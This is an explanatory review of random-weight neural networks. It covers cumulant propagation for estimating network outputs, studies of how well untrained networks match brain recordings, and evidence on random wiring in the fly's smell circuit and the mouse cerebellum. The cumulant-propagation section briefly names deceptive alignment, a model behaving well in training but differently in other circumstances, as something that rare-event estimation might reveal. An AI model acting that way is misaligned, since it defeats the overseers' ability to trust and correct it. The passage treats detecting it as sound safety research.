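The method, called cumulant propagation, carries these quantities through the network:

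1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K, and start with the cumulants of the input.
2. At each weight matrix W, compute the new cumulants as weighted sums of the old ones. A covariance matrix Σ, for instance, becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. At each activation, expand the activation function in polynomials suited to Gaussian signals, and use a limited number of terms to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, read off the first cumulant, which is the estimated average.

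This works in wide random networks because each unit adds up many signals, which makes its distribution nearly Gaussian. Covariances between different units are typically around 1/√n in a network of width n, so the neglected terms are small. A unit's own variance does not shrink with width, so the method must treat it more exactly. With this and one other correction, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, whereas otherwise it does not fall as width grows.

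Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε, and each run takes roughly n² operations, for a total of about n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε² operations, which is n times fewer. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activations, and it requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks 256 units wide. With four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. The advantage was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but the method did worse than sampling with eight when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the code is not optimised for the hardware.

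Cumulant propagation is meant to help find rare but dangerous behaviour. An event with a probability of one in 570,000 will probably not appear in 5,695 samples. Using about as many operations as it takes to run those samples, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities that small with a relative error below 30%. ARC hopes that such estimates could eventually reveal deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but would act differently in other circumstances. Engineers could also train a model directly on the estimates to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in the training examples. In a small trial where one network learned to imitate another, training on the estimates worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

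Wu and colleagues call their method mechanistic because it reasons from the weights, as mechanistic interpretability does. However, it produces a numerical estimate rather than a description of features or an algorithm that a person could understand. This may be an advantage for ARC's purpose, since the estimate could be useful even when no simple description of the network exists.

The method relies on random weights because it tracks only the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian. In a trained network, some specific higher-order departures may matter much more. In the coin-toss example, a method that tracked only means and covariances would miss the relation between X, Y and Z entirely. Random weights rarely produce strong relations of this kind, but training may produce them if they lower the loss.

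ARC suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track and updating this advice at every training step. Another idea is to treat trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. Wu and colleagues expect that finding the structure will require the training history as well as the final weights. They also make a conjecture, which they describe as bold, that given this history, reasoning from the weights can always match or beat any other way of estimating a network's average behaviour. This would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play a game.

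## How well do untrained networks match brain recordings?

Untrained networks match some brain recordings surprisingly well, although the result depends heavily on how researchers measure the match. Neuroscientists use trained networks as models of the brain because the networks' activations predict recorded brain activity unusually well, and a common explanation is that the brain and the network have learned similar things. If an untrained network matches the recordings about as well, the match must instead come from the architecture, the input or the measure.

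### Two measures of brain alignment

Researchers present the same images or sentences to a brain and to a network, then compare the brain's responses with the activations in one layer of the network. They can measure the brain's responses with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, or with implanted electrodes, which record electrical activity directly.

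One measure is linear prediction. For each voxel or electrode, researchers find the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − w · x)² + λ‖w‖²

where x lists the layer's activations for one image, y is the recorded response to that image, and the sum runs over the training images. The last term keeps the weights small, and the method is called ridge regression. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new images.

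The other measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), fits no weights. It compares two tables of distances between images, one for the brain and one for the network. The distance between two images is usually 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the patterns of activity they evoke. The score is normally the rank correlation between the two tables. For example, if the distances in the brain are 0.2 for a cat and a dog, 0.8 for the dog and a lorry, and 0.9 for the cat and the lorry, and the network's distances are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 1 because the order is the same in both tables.

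Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling from repeated recordings or from how well one person's brain activity matches another's.

Linear prediction favours networks with many units. Suppose a brain region responds only to the contrast of an image, and a random layer has 1,000 units, each with a correlation of just 0.1 with contrast and otherwise unrelated to the others. With enough training images, a regression can combine the 1,000 weak signals and predict the region's responses with a correlation of 0.95. RSA cannot reweight the units. Contrast accounts for only about 1% of the average squared distance between images in this layer, so the layer's squared distances correlate with the brain's at only about 0.3.

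Fitting a linear regression from a layer of an untrained network to brain recordings is the random-features method with the recordings as labels. A high score shows that the layer contains the relevant information in a form a linear regression can use, but the regression learned from brain data how to extract it.

### Untrained networks and visual cortex

The strongest evidence for the role of architecture in vision comes from Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. They used several types of untrained network to predict the responses of visual cortex in monkeys and humans. Convolutional networks predicted these responses well if they used pooling to reduce the number of positions in the image and had a very large number of channels (sets of units that apply the same filter at every position) in later layers. The best of these networks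 rivalled trained ones. Adding units to fully connected networks or transformers helped much less, as did adding channels to convolutional networks with key parts of their architecture disabled.

This comparison addresses the main worry about linear prediction, which is that a large number of random features might be enough for a good match. If they were, the other architectures should have improved as much with size. Convolution applies the same small filters everywhere, and pooling makes the result less sensitive to exact position, so both build in facts about images that a plain network would have to learn. However, the study shows only that such an architecture can produce a good match without training, not that a trained network's match comes from its architecture.

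In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) measured how alignment changes with training in more than 600 networks. The ventral stream is the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition, from primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT). For each area, they used linear regression to predict responses recorded from 88 to 168 neurons or electrodes. They also tested behavioural alignment on 240 images by training a classifier on each network's activations and checking whether it confused the same objects as primates.

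Fully convolutional networks such as ResNets already had considerable neural alignment at initialisation. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, started lower and needed more data, but all the architectures reached similar levels with enough training. Behavioural alignment was close to zero in every untrained network. An untrained layer can therefore help predict the activity of an animal's neurons without supporting the judgements the animal makes with them.

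Training improved alignment with behaviour the most, followed by alignment with IT, V4, V2 and V1. This fits the idea that architecture provides much of the match to early visual areas, while object recognition depends on learning. But Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that neural alignment levels off at about 0.48 out of a maximum of 1, however much computing power goes into training, while behavioural alignment keeps improving.

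### Untrained language models

Schrimpf and colleagues reported a similar result for language in 2021, in *The neural architecture of language*. They tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening to text. On some of the recordings, the best transformers predicted nearly all the variation that any model could predict given the noise. Many models also scored well with random weights. Training raised scores by 53% on average, and architectures that scored well before training tended to score well afterwards (correlation 0.74).

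AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, investigated which parts of the transformer architecture make untrained models match brain recordings. In each model, they selected the units that respond more to language than to a control condition, much as neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas. They removed or replaced parts of untrained transformers and compared the resulting models with five sets of brain recordings. The way the model splits text into tokens and the use of several attention heads mattered most to the match. They proposed that the human language system may resemble a shallow untrained encoder followed by a trained decoder.

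At least some of these scores can be explained more simply, by the length of a sentence and its position in a passage. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi et al., 2024) reanalysed the three datasets from the 2021 study, concentrating on fMRI recordings of people reading short passages. On these recordings, untrained models predicted nothing beyond what those two features predicted. Both features are easy to recover from an untrained transformer because its input includes position vectors. The result removes much of the support for the claim that the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like, at least for this dataset.

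Feghhi and colleagues also found a problem with how earlier studies split the data. Brain signals drift slowly, so recordings made seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, most test sentences have close neighbours in the training set. With random splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. Keeping whole stretches of text in the same set avoids this problem. Even then, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors accounted for most of what trained models could predict, so the criticism applies to trained models too.

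*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (Subramaniam et al., 2024) kept stretches of data together in this way and found a clear benefit of training. Seven young people with epilepsy, aged 4 to 19, watched films while 1,090 electrodes inside their brains recorded activity. The researchers predicted the recordings from vision, language and combined vision-language models, each with trained and with random weights.

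Every trained model beat its random counterpart, with a mean gain in correlation of 0.107 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.238). This is large given that the average correlation across all electrodes and all models, trained and untrained, was only 0.142 even at each electrode's best moment. In a direct statistical comparison, the trained models did better at all 278 electrodes tested. The reported counts are not entirely consistent, since 498 electrodes passed an initial filter but the results account for only 398. This hardly affects the conclusion, which also agrees with the large advantage of trained models in *Reason to Play*.

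The evidence on language therefore favours trained networks more clearly than the 2021 result suggested. After testing 34 checkpoints of models in eight sizes, AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves reported in 2025 that alignment with brain recordings develops during training, along with a model's command of linguistic rules.

### Units that prefer numbers or faces

Other researchers look for individual units in untrained networks that behave like known neurons, instead of using overall scores. Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of objects, and others to faces. Newly hatched chicks can compare small numbers, so some of this selectivity may not need visual experience.

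In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim and colleagues (2021) showed dot patterns to an untrained AlexNet. They called a unit number-selective if its response depended on the number of dots but did not differ between sets of patterns that varied in properties such as total dot area. This test should exclude units that respond only to total dot area. Many units passed, each of which responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, and a classifier trained on their responses could judge which of two patterns had more dots.

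Kim and colleagues attribute this tuning to random combinations of simpler responses. Some units respond more as the number of dots n rises, and others respond less. Suppose that one unit's response is 6√n and another's is 30 − n, and that a unit in the next layer adds them, subtracts 34 and applies ReLU. Its output rises from 1 for one dot to a peak of 5 for nine dots, then falls to 1 for 25 dots and 0 for 30, so the unit is tuned to nine without having been trained to count.

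In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek and colleagues, 2021), the same research group found units in randomly initialised networks that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. A classifier trained on only these units' responses could detect faces. Other units responded selectively to various non-face objects.

That last finding makes the face result less special. A large random layer contains units with many different preferences, and the researchers used labelled images to find the ones they were looking for. The layer that Kim and colleagues studied has 43,264 units, so even a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 43 of them if no unit had any real preference. The reported units also passed further tests, such as responding similarly to neurons in monkeys, so chance alone is a poor explanation. The studies show that selectivity can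 arise without learning, but not that it arises this way in animals or that an untrained brain could use it without learning how to read out the right units.

### The dispute over primary visual cortex

V1 is where architecture alone is most likely to be enough to match brain recordings, because many neurons there respond to simple properties such as edges and contrast. Truzzi and Cusack had already reported that networks with random weights can match early visual areas. In 2026, Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, first strengthened this claim and then largely withdrew it in three sole-authored preprints. None of the three has a record of peer review.

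*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) used fMRI recordings of three people who each saw 720 photographs from the THINGS collection. It compared a small untrained convolutional network with copies trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images by four learning rules, including standard backpropagation, with five random seeds each. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the untrained network had a representational similarity analysis (RSA) score of 0.053, and the network trained by backpropagation scored 0.022. In an area that responds to objects, the network trained by backpropagation scored higher, at 0.008 compared with −0.003 for the untrained network.

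These scores are very low, partly because the recording was noisy (the lower estimate of the noise ceiling at V1 was only 0.051). But the untrained network was also no better a model of V1 than each photograph's average brightness, a single number that Leutenegger notes scored 0.054.

The second preprint, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), tracked the scores during training, with the same number of people, photographs and seeds. It reported that one pass through the training data cut the V1 score under backpropagation from 0.102 to 0.011, while two more biologically plausible rules preserved much more of it. A correction later withdrew the comparison between rules. Because of a software fault, two of the networks had rescaled their activations for every batch of test images, while the others used stored values. Once the fault was fixed, one of the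 two biologically plausible rules reduced the V1 score more than backpropagation did.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026) tests whether the remaining claim depends on the analysis. It uses the same three people and 720 photographs, and adds eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), who all saw the same 515 images three times. The main analysis predicts voxel responses linearly from the network's first block, using only voxels that respond consistently to repeated images. Leutenegger divided the photographs into eight groups, predicted the responses to each group from a model fitted to the other seven, and chose the ridge penalty by a further split within those seven. The trained network did better than the untrained one at every level of spatial detail in THINGS, with every seed, and in all eight people in NSD.

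The table gives the untrained network's score minus the trained one's, so a positive number means the untrained network scored higher. Normalising a voxel means subtracting its average response and dividing by its standard deviation.

| Measure and treatment of the data | THINGS (3 people) | NSD (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | −0.043 | −0.054 |
| RSA, raw brain responses | +0.100 | +0.116 |
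| RSA, voxels normalised over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| RSA, voxels normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| RSA, raw brain responses, network units normalised | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| RSA, raw brain responses, strength of response removed from both tables | +0.021 | −0.009 |

The original result used the third row. A THINGS volunteer had 12 scanning sessions but saw all 720 photographs in one of them. Normalising over all 12 sessions therefore left in each voxel's responses any shift peculiar to that session. The NSD images were spread over 30 sessions, so these shifts mostly averaged out.

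### How a shared profile creates an advantage

A pattern of activity shared by all images changes what the correlation distance measures. Suppose every image evokes the same profile across the voxels, with strength 2 if its contrast is high and 0.5 if its contrast is low. Each image also adds its own pattern, which has half the magnitude of the profile at strength 1 and is unrelated to any other pattern. The distance is then 0.06 between two high-contrast images, 0.50 between two low-contrast images and 0.31 between a high-contrast and a low-contrast image. These distances mostly reflect how strongly each image drives the shared profile and reveal little about what else the images have in common.

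The same thing happens in a network whose units have different average activations. In NSD, the correlation between a network's distances and those expected from response strength alone was 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained one. Both networks matched how strongly V1 responded to each image about equally well, but the untrained network scored higher because its distances depended more on response strength. Linear prediction is not affected, because a shared profile only adds a constant to each voxel, which the regression absorbs.

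The best evidence for this explanation is that Leutenegger recorded a prediction, before downloading the raw NSD data, that the untrained network would have an advantage if the analysis used raw responses. It did in all eight people. The advantage appeared in only one of 28 distinct ways of running the analysis, and removing the effect of response strength eliminated it.

There are also reasons for caution. The plan for the main analysis was not public, and some of the THINGS results were known before the analysis was complete. Of 88 predictions written down in advance, 24 failed. In THINGS, the untrained network also keeps an unexplained advantage of 0.023 with ordinary Euclidean distance, which a shared profile cannot affect. The language model Claude wrote analysis code and drafted most of the text, although Leutenegger takes responsibility for it. Independent replication would be valuable,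 but Leutenegger reports the failures unusually openly and has little reason to favour the conclusion.

The result is strong evidence against the earlier V1 claim but much weaker evidence against Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, who used linear prediction and networks with a very large number of channels. The first block of Leutenegger's network has only 32. The November preprint also tested six larger architectures with RSA in NSD, and all six did better after training. It did not test the wide networks, which provide the strongest evidence for the role of architecture.

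A simple description of each image's brightness and contrast at different positions predicted V1 recordings better than all the small networks, trained or untrained. In NSD, at a moderate level of spatial detail, it scored 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. Because such a simple baseline beat both networks, the difference between them is weak evidence about what learning contributes to V1.

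### Stricter comparisons

Two networks with the same prediction score may predict different parts of the brain's response. If one pattern across voxels accounts for 95% of the variation in a region, a model that captures this pattern can miss everything else the region represents and lose only 5% of the variation.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, propose a way to detect this. They first use repeated recordings to find the directions in a region's response space that one half of the repetitions can predict in the other half. They then ask how much of each direction a model's predictions recover. If u is a direction of length 1 and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the model's predictions, the recovered share is

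‖Qᵀu‖²

which is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along u and 0 if they cannot vary along it at all.

A study using the NSD recordings of eight people compared four image architectures with trained and random weights. In 29 cases, the two versions of an architecture had almost the same prediction accuracy, differing by 0.0024 on average, but the average recovered share was 0.149 higher for the trained version. In 23 of the 29 cases, the difference in recovered share was larger than 90% of the differences between human brains with similarly close prediction scores, and the trained version had the higher share in 21 of those 23. This supports the suspicion that nearly equal prediction scores can hide a real effect of training. The method still depends on linear regression and covers only early and intermediate visual areas.

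*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that involves several regions at once. Each brain region has its own pattern of similarities to the others. The activity of V1, for example, resembles that of neighbouring V2 more than that of areas further along the visual pathway. A network layer that truly resembles V1 should show the same pattern. The pattern for a region is the list of its alignment scores with every region in another person's brain, and the test correlates this list with the corresponding list for a network layer.

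Höfling and colleagues compared 47 trained models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. In almost every brain region, the best models' linear predictions were at least as accurate as those made from another person's brain, so this score can hardly separate good models any further. The patterns across regions were very similar from person to person, yet even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a good prediction score may be enough for a tool that predicts brain activity, but that claiming a network computes in the same way as the brain requires stronger evidence. By that standard, high prediction scores do not show that a network reproduces the brain's computations, whether its weights are random or trained.

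## Does the brain rely on random wiring?

Prediction scores test only indirectly whether the brain computes with random connections. Anatomists can test this more directly by tracing the connections between neurons and comparing them with what chance would produce. They have done so most thoroughly in the part of the fruit fly's brain that learns about smells and in the cerebellum, which helps to correct movements. Both contain a circuit that resembles a layer of random features with a trained readout.

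### The fruit fly's smell circuit

Smell signals reach the fly's brain through about 50 channels, each carrying signals from one type of receptor. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the next stages. On each side of the brain, about 150 projection neurons carry the signals to some 2,000 Kenyon cells in a structure called the mushroom body. Each Kenyon cell has about five claw-shaped endings, each of which wraps around one bouton, a swelling through which a projection neuron passes on its signal. Few Kenyon cells respond to any one smell, because each fires only if several of its inputs are active together and because inhibition acts across the whole mushroom body. Learning probably changes the connections from the Kenyon cells to a few dozen output neurons.

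The best-known test of whether this wiring is random is *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Caron, Ruta and colleagues, 2013). The researchers labelled one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies and used dye to trace about half of its claws back to their channels. No two cells had the same combination of inputs. This is weak evidence by itself, because even a completely random draw would produce only about one match. There are about 20,000 ways to choose three channels from 50, and 200 cells form about 20,000 pairs.

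A stronger test compared the table of cells and channels with shuffled versions of it. If certain channels tended to supply the same cells, the real table would have contained stronger patterns than the shuffled ones. It did not, although some channels supplied many more cells than others.

### Expanding, then keeping the strongest

In 2017, Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha proposed that the fly's olfactory circuit works like locality-sensitive hashing, a computing method that gives similar items similar tags so that a search can find near matches quickly. The fly's version expands the input into many random combinations and keeps only the strongest responses.

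Suppose there are four channels and six Kenyon cells, each of which adds up two channels. A banana activates channels A to D with strengths 7, 4, 2 and 1, a riper banana with 6, 5, 3 and 0, and smoke with 1, 3, 6 and 5. Inhibition silences all but the two most active cells, shown in bold.

| Kenyon cell | Channels | Banana | Riper banana | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | **11** | **11** | 4 |
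| 2 | A + C | **9** | **9** | 7 |
| 3 | A + D | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | B + C | 6 | 8 | **9** |
| 5 | B + D | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | C + D | 3 | 3 | **11** |

If the fly gets a shock while smelling the banana, it can weaken the connections from cells 1 and 2 to an output neuron that promotes approach. It will then avoid the riper banana too, but still respond to smoke as before. If learning acted directly on the four channels, it could not separate the smells so easily, since the banana and the smoke both activate all four.

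Four channels form only six pairs, so six cells can cover them all. With 50 channels and six inputs per cell, there are about 16 million combinations, and random connections are an easy way to spread 2,000 cells widely among them. In tests on standard image and word datasets, Dasgupta and colleagues found near matches more accurately with this scheme than with a conventional hashing method, especially when the tags were short. These results show that the scheme is useful, but a varied, non-random wiring pattern might work equally well.

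Mukherjee and Huberman (2022), in *Why Neural Networks Work*, extend the idea to artificial networks. They argue that architecture and initialisation do most of the work and that training makes only a small correction. Their main support is a theorem by Dasgupta and Tosh about a random layer of d units, of which about k are active for any input. If the inputs lie on a surface of m dimensions, the error in approximating a suitable function shrinks roughly as

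(k/d)^(1/m)

The theorem does not support such a strong conclusion. Each outgoing weight is the average of the target function over the inputs that activate its unit, so it already contains the information that training would have to supply. The error also shrinks slowly as units are added if m is large. With k fixed and m = 10, halving the error bound takes 1,024 times as many units.

### How many inputs should each cell have?

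The cerebellum expands its inputs in a similar way. Mossy fibres, which come from many parts of the nervous system, connect to a much larger number of granule cells, and each Purkinje cell combines signals from tens of thousands of granule cells. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that this expansion separates similar patterns of activity so that Purkinje cells can learn different responses to them. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation in feedforward networks* (Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver, 2017) gives a range of two to seven inputs per granule cell and notes that cells in similar circuits elsewhere in the nervous system also have few inputs.

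Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated in 2017 how many inputs would be best. They measured the dimension of the cells' activity, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies:

dimension = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If all n variances are equal, the dimension is n, and if one is much larger than the rest, it is close to 1. A higher dimension usually lets a linear readout learn more distinctions.

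The number of inputs per cell involves a trade-off. With one input each, 2,000 Kenyon cells could copy only 50 different signals. With many inputs, the cells become too similar, because two cells that each sample K of 50 channels at random share K/50 of their inputs on average, which is 12% for six inputs and 50% for 25. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that the dimension of the representation peaks close to the numbers anatomists observe, about four inputs for granule cells and seven for Kenyon cells.

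The calculation assumes that the input connections are fixed. When Litwin-Kumar and colleagues trained those connections too, dense wiring became better than sparse wiring. This may help explain why neurons in the cerebral cortex have thousands of inputs, and it suggests that the random-features model suits the fly better than the cortex.

### Mixed selectivity

Random mixing could still be useful in the cortex. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on a combination of things, such as a certain picture during a certain task. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and then take one of two kinds of memory test. They estimated the dimension of the activity from how many ways a linear readout could divide the task's conditions into two groups.

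Suppose the correct response is "yes" only for picture 1 in the first task and picture 2 in the second. If each neuron responds only to the picture or only to the task, no linear readout can produce the correct responses, for the same reason that no straight line separates inputs with equal signs from inputs with opposite signs. A neuron that responds only to picture 1 in the first task helps a linear readout produce them, and random connections followed by a threshold create many such neurons.

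The dimension was close to its maximum when the monkeys answered correctly. It fell when they made mistakes, even though the readout could still identify the pictures they had seen. This suggests that the mixtures matter for behaviour. However, the monkeys had trained on the task for a long time, so the recordings do not show whether random wiring or learning produced the mixtures.

### What wiring maps show in the fly

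A connectome is a map of the connections in a piece of nervous tissue. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and follow each neuron from slice to slice. Zheng and colleagues used such images of one fly to trace 7,102 claws on 1,356 Kenyon cells. They found a cluster of channels that supplied the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance, and nearly all of these channels respond mainly to food smells.

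What counts as chance depends on the null model, the random wiring scheme used for comparison. Zheng and colleagues used four.

| Null model | How it assigns inputs to claws | Does the food cluster still stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| Random glomerulus | Every channel is equally likely | Yes, most strongly |
| Random bouton | Every bouton is equally likely | Yes |
| Random claw | Each bouton keeps its real number of claws | Yes, but less |
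| Local random | Each claw connects to one of the five nearest boutons | No |

The food cluster supplied input to 1,916 claws. The random bouton model predicted 1,422 on average, and the local random model, in which claws connect to nearby boutons at random, predicted 1,891. Random connections between neighbours could therefore produce most of the observed structure. However, the neurons' positions are not random. The projection neurons for food smells end close together, in regions where two of the three main classes of Kenyon cell have most of their claws.

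Caron and colleagues probably missed this structure because their sample was too small. When Zheng and colleagues reduced their own data to the same size, the food cluster disappeared. The result also depends on the choice of null model. An analysis of a second fly, *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, described the departure from randomness as modest. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it appeared modest because the paper's initial comparison already allowed for the uneven output of different channels.

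Cheng, Charng and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila*, used the more complete map of the second fly, with 1,745 Kenyon cells. They shuffled the connections while preserving how many each neuron and bouton had. The α/β Kenyon cells received most of their input from food channels. The γ Kenyon cells received input from all kinds of channels, including some pheromone channels that supply few other cells. The combinations of channels reaching individual γ cells were closer to random, and in simulations this class could represent the greatest variety of smells.

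Cheng and colleagues also used the map to predict how strongly each class would respond to eight smells, then measured the responses in other flies. The predictions explained 57% of the variation in the differences between classes, while shuffled networks did not reproduce these differences. This is good evidence that some of the structure is common to all flies. Similar responses in different animals would not be enough to show this, because an output neuron that adds up many randomly wired cells can respond similarly in every fly. Differences between whole classes are harder to explain without wiring preferences.

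It is less clear whether the structure helps the fly. In a simulation by Zheng and colleagues, the real wiring was worse at distinguishing smells than the fully random glomerulus model, unless all the activity came through the overrepresented channels. The fly may be trading some general ability for better discrimination of common and important smells, but the simulation left out much of the surrounding circuitry.

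### Conflicting results in the cerebellum

Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues tested the assumption of random wiring in a mouse's cerebellum in *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (2022). The figures here come from their 2021 preprint, *Structured connectivity in the cerebellum enables noise-resilient pattern separation*. They compared the wiring with a random network model that had realistic anatomical limits on which cells could connect. Pairs of granule cells shared two or more mossy fibre boutons more often than the model predicted. The best-connected third of boutons also connected to four times as many granule cells as the least-connected third.

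Sharing inputs makes granule cells more alike, which reduces the dimension of their activity, but the duplicated signals are also better protected from noise. In simulations, the real wiring was more resilient to noise than random wiring and lost very little overall capacity.

In *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026) found the opposite in another part of the mouse cerebellum. They studied 53 granule cells and the 166 mossy fibre terminals connected to them. Their null models connected each granule cell at random to terminals within a sphere around it. The sphere's radius was either the average or the greatest observed reach of the cells' branches. The real cells shared fewer terminals than the cells in either model.

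Han and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be wired differently, but the null model could also be responsible. It appears to include only the 166 terminals that at least one of the 53 cells contacted. Random connections would leave some of these unused and crowd onto the others, which exaggerates the sharing expected by chance. A rough calculation that ignores distance shows how large this effect could be. If the cells' roughly 212 connections were spread at random over 166 terminals, there would be about 130 cases of two cells sharing a terminal, whereas the reported averages imply about 52. If they were spread at random over 410 terminals, they would reach about 166 of them and create about 54 such cases. The observed sharing may therefore be close to random.

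Their other main finding, that some granule cells prefer one chemical type of mossy fibre, does not depend on the amount of sharing. But only 13 of the 53 cells met the criterion for such a preference, and about a fifth would meet it by chance, so a larger sample is needed.

### Unspecified wiring and random wiring

Wiring is unspecified if an animal's genes do not determine which individual cells connect. Researchers can test this by comparing animals with the same genes. Wiring is statistically random, relative to a null model, if the known connections contain no pattern beyond what that model predicts. Researchers can test this in a single animal by comparing its connections with the model's predictions.

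Whether wiring looks random is a separate question from whether genes specify it. Learning can produce highly organised connections that no gene specifies. Genes could also completely specify an irregular table of connections, the same in every fly, that passes every test of randomness.

The wiring of Kenyon cells seems unspecified in detail but not fully random. Individual cells vary a great deal: in an earlier study that Zheng and colleagues describe, only two of 23 Kenyon cells recorded in 27 flies responded identically to smells. In the connectomes, however, certain groups of channels connect preferentially to certain classes of cells. Visual wiring also combines structure and randomness. According to *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body*, only 469 of 7,851 visual projection neurons supply a certain type of Kenyon cell, directly or indirectly. The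 membership of this 6% seems largely fixed, but the Kenyon cells sample from it at random.

These maps also come from adults, so experience could have produced some of the structure. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence against this for the fly, since mutants without a normal sense of smell still have similar proportions of inputs to each class of Kenyon cell. In the mouse, it is less clear how much of the wiring predates experience.

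### How much wiring can a genome specify?

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

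The calculation shows that the genome cannot specify most connections in the human brain individually, but it does not show that they are random. A short rule such as "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" can specify billions of connections in a regular pattern. A shortage of space in the genome also cannot explain the variation between Kenyon cells, because listing the channel for every claw on one side of the fly's brain would take only about 60,000 bits, and the fly's genome holds more than 200 million.

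Zador concludes that evolution has selected rules for growing useful circuits, and the appendix to *Double-Scoring* draws a similar conclusion about horses. A newborn brain may therefore be more like a trained network than a randomly initialised one.

Even the Kenyon cells, the closest biological match to a random layer, have a tightly controlled distribution of connections. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that when the ratio of projection neurons to Kenyon cells changes, Kenyon cells still grow their usual number of claws, and the projection neurons adjust their output to match. The inputs to each claw are partly random, but development controls the number of claws and the positions and classes of the cells.
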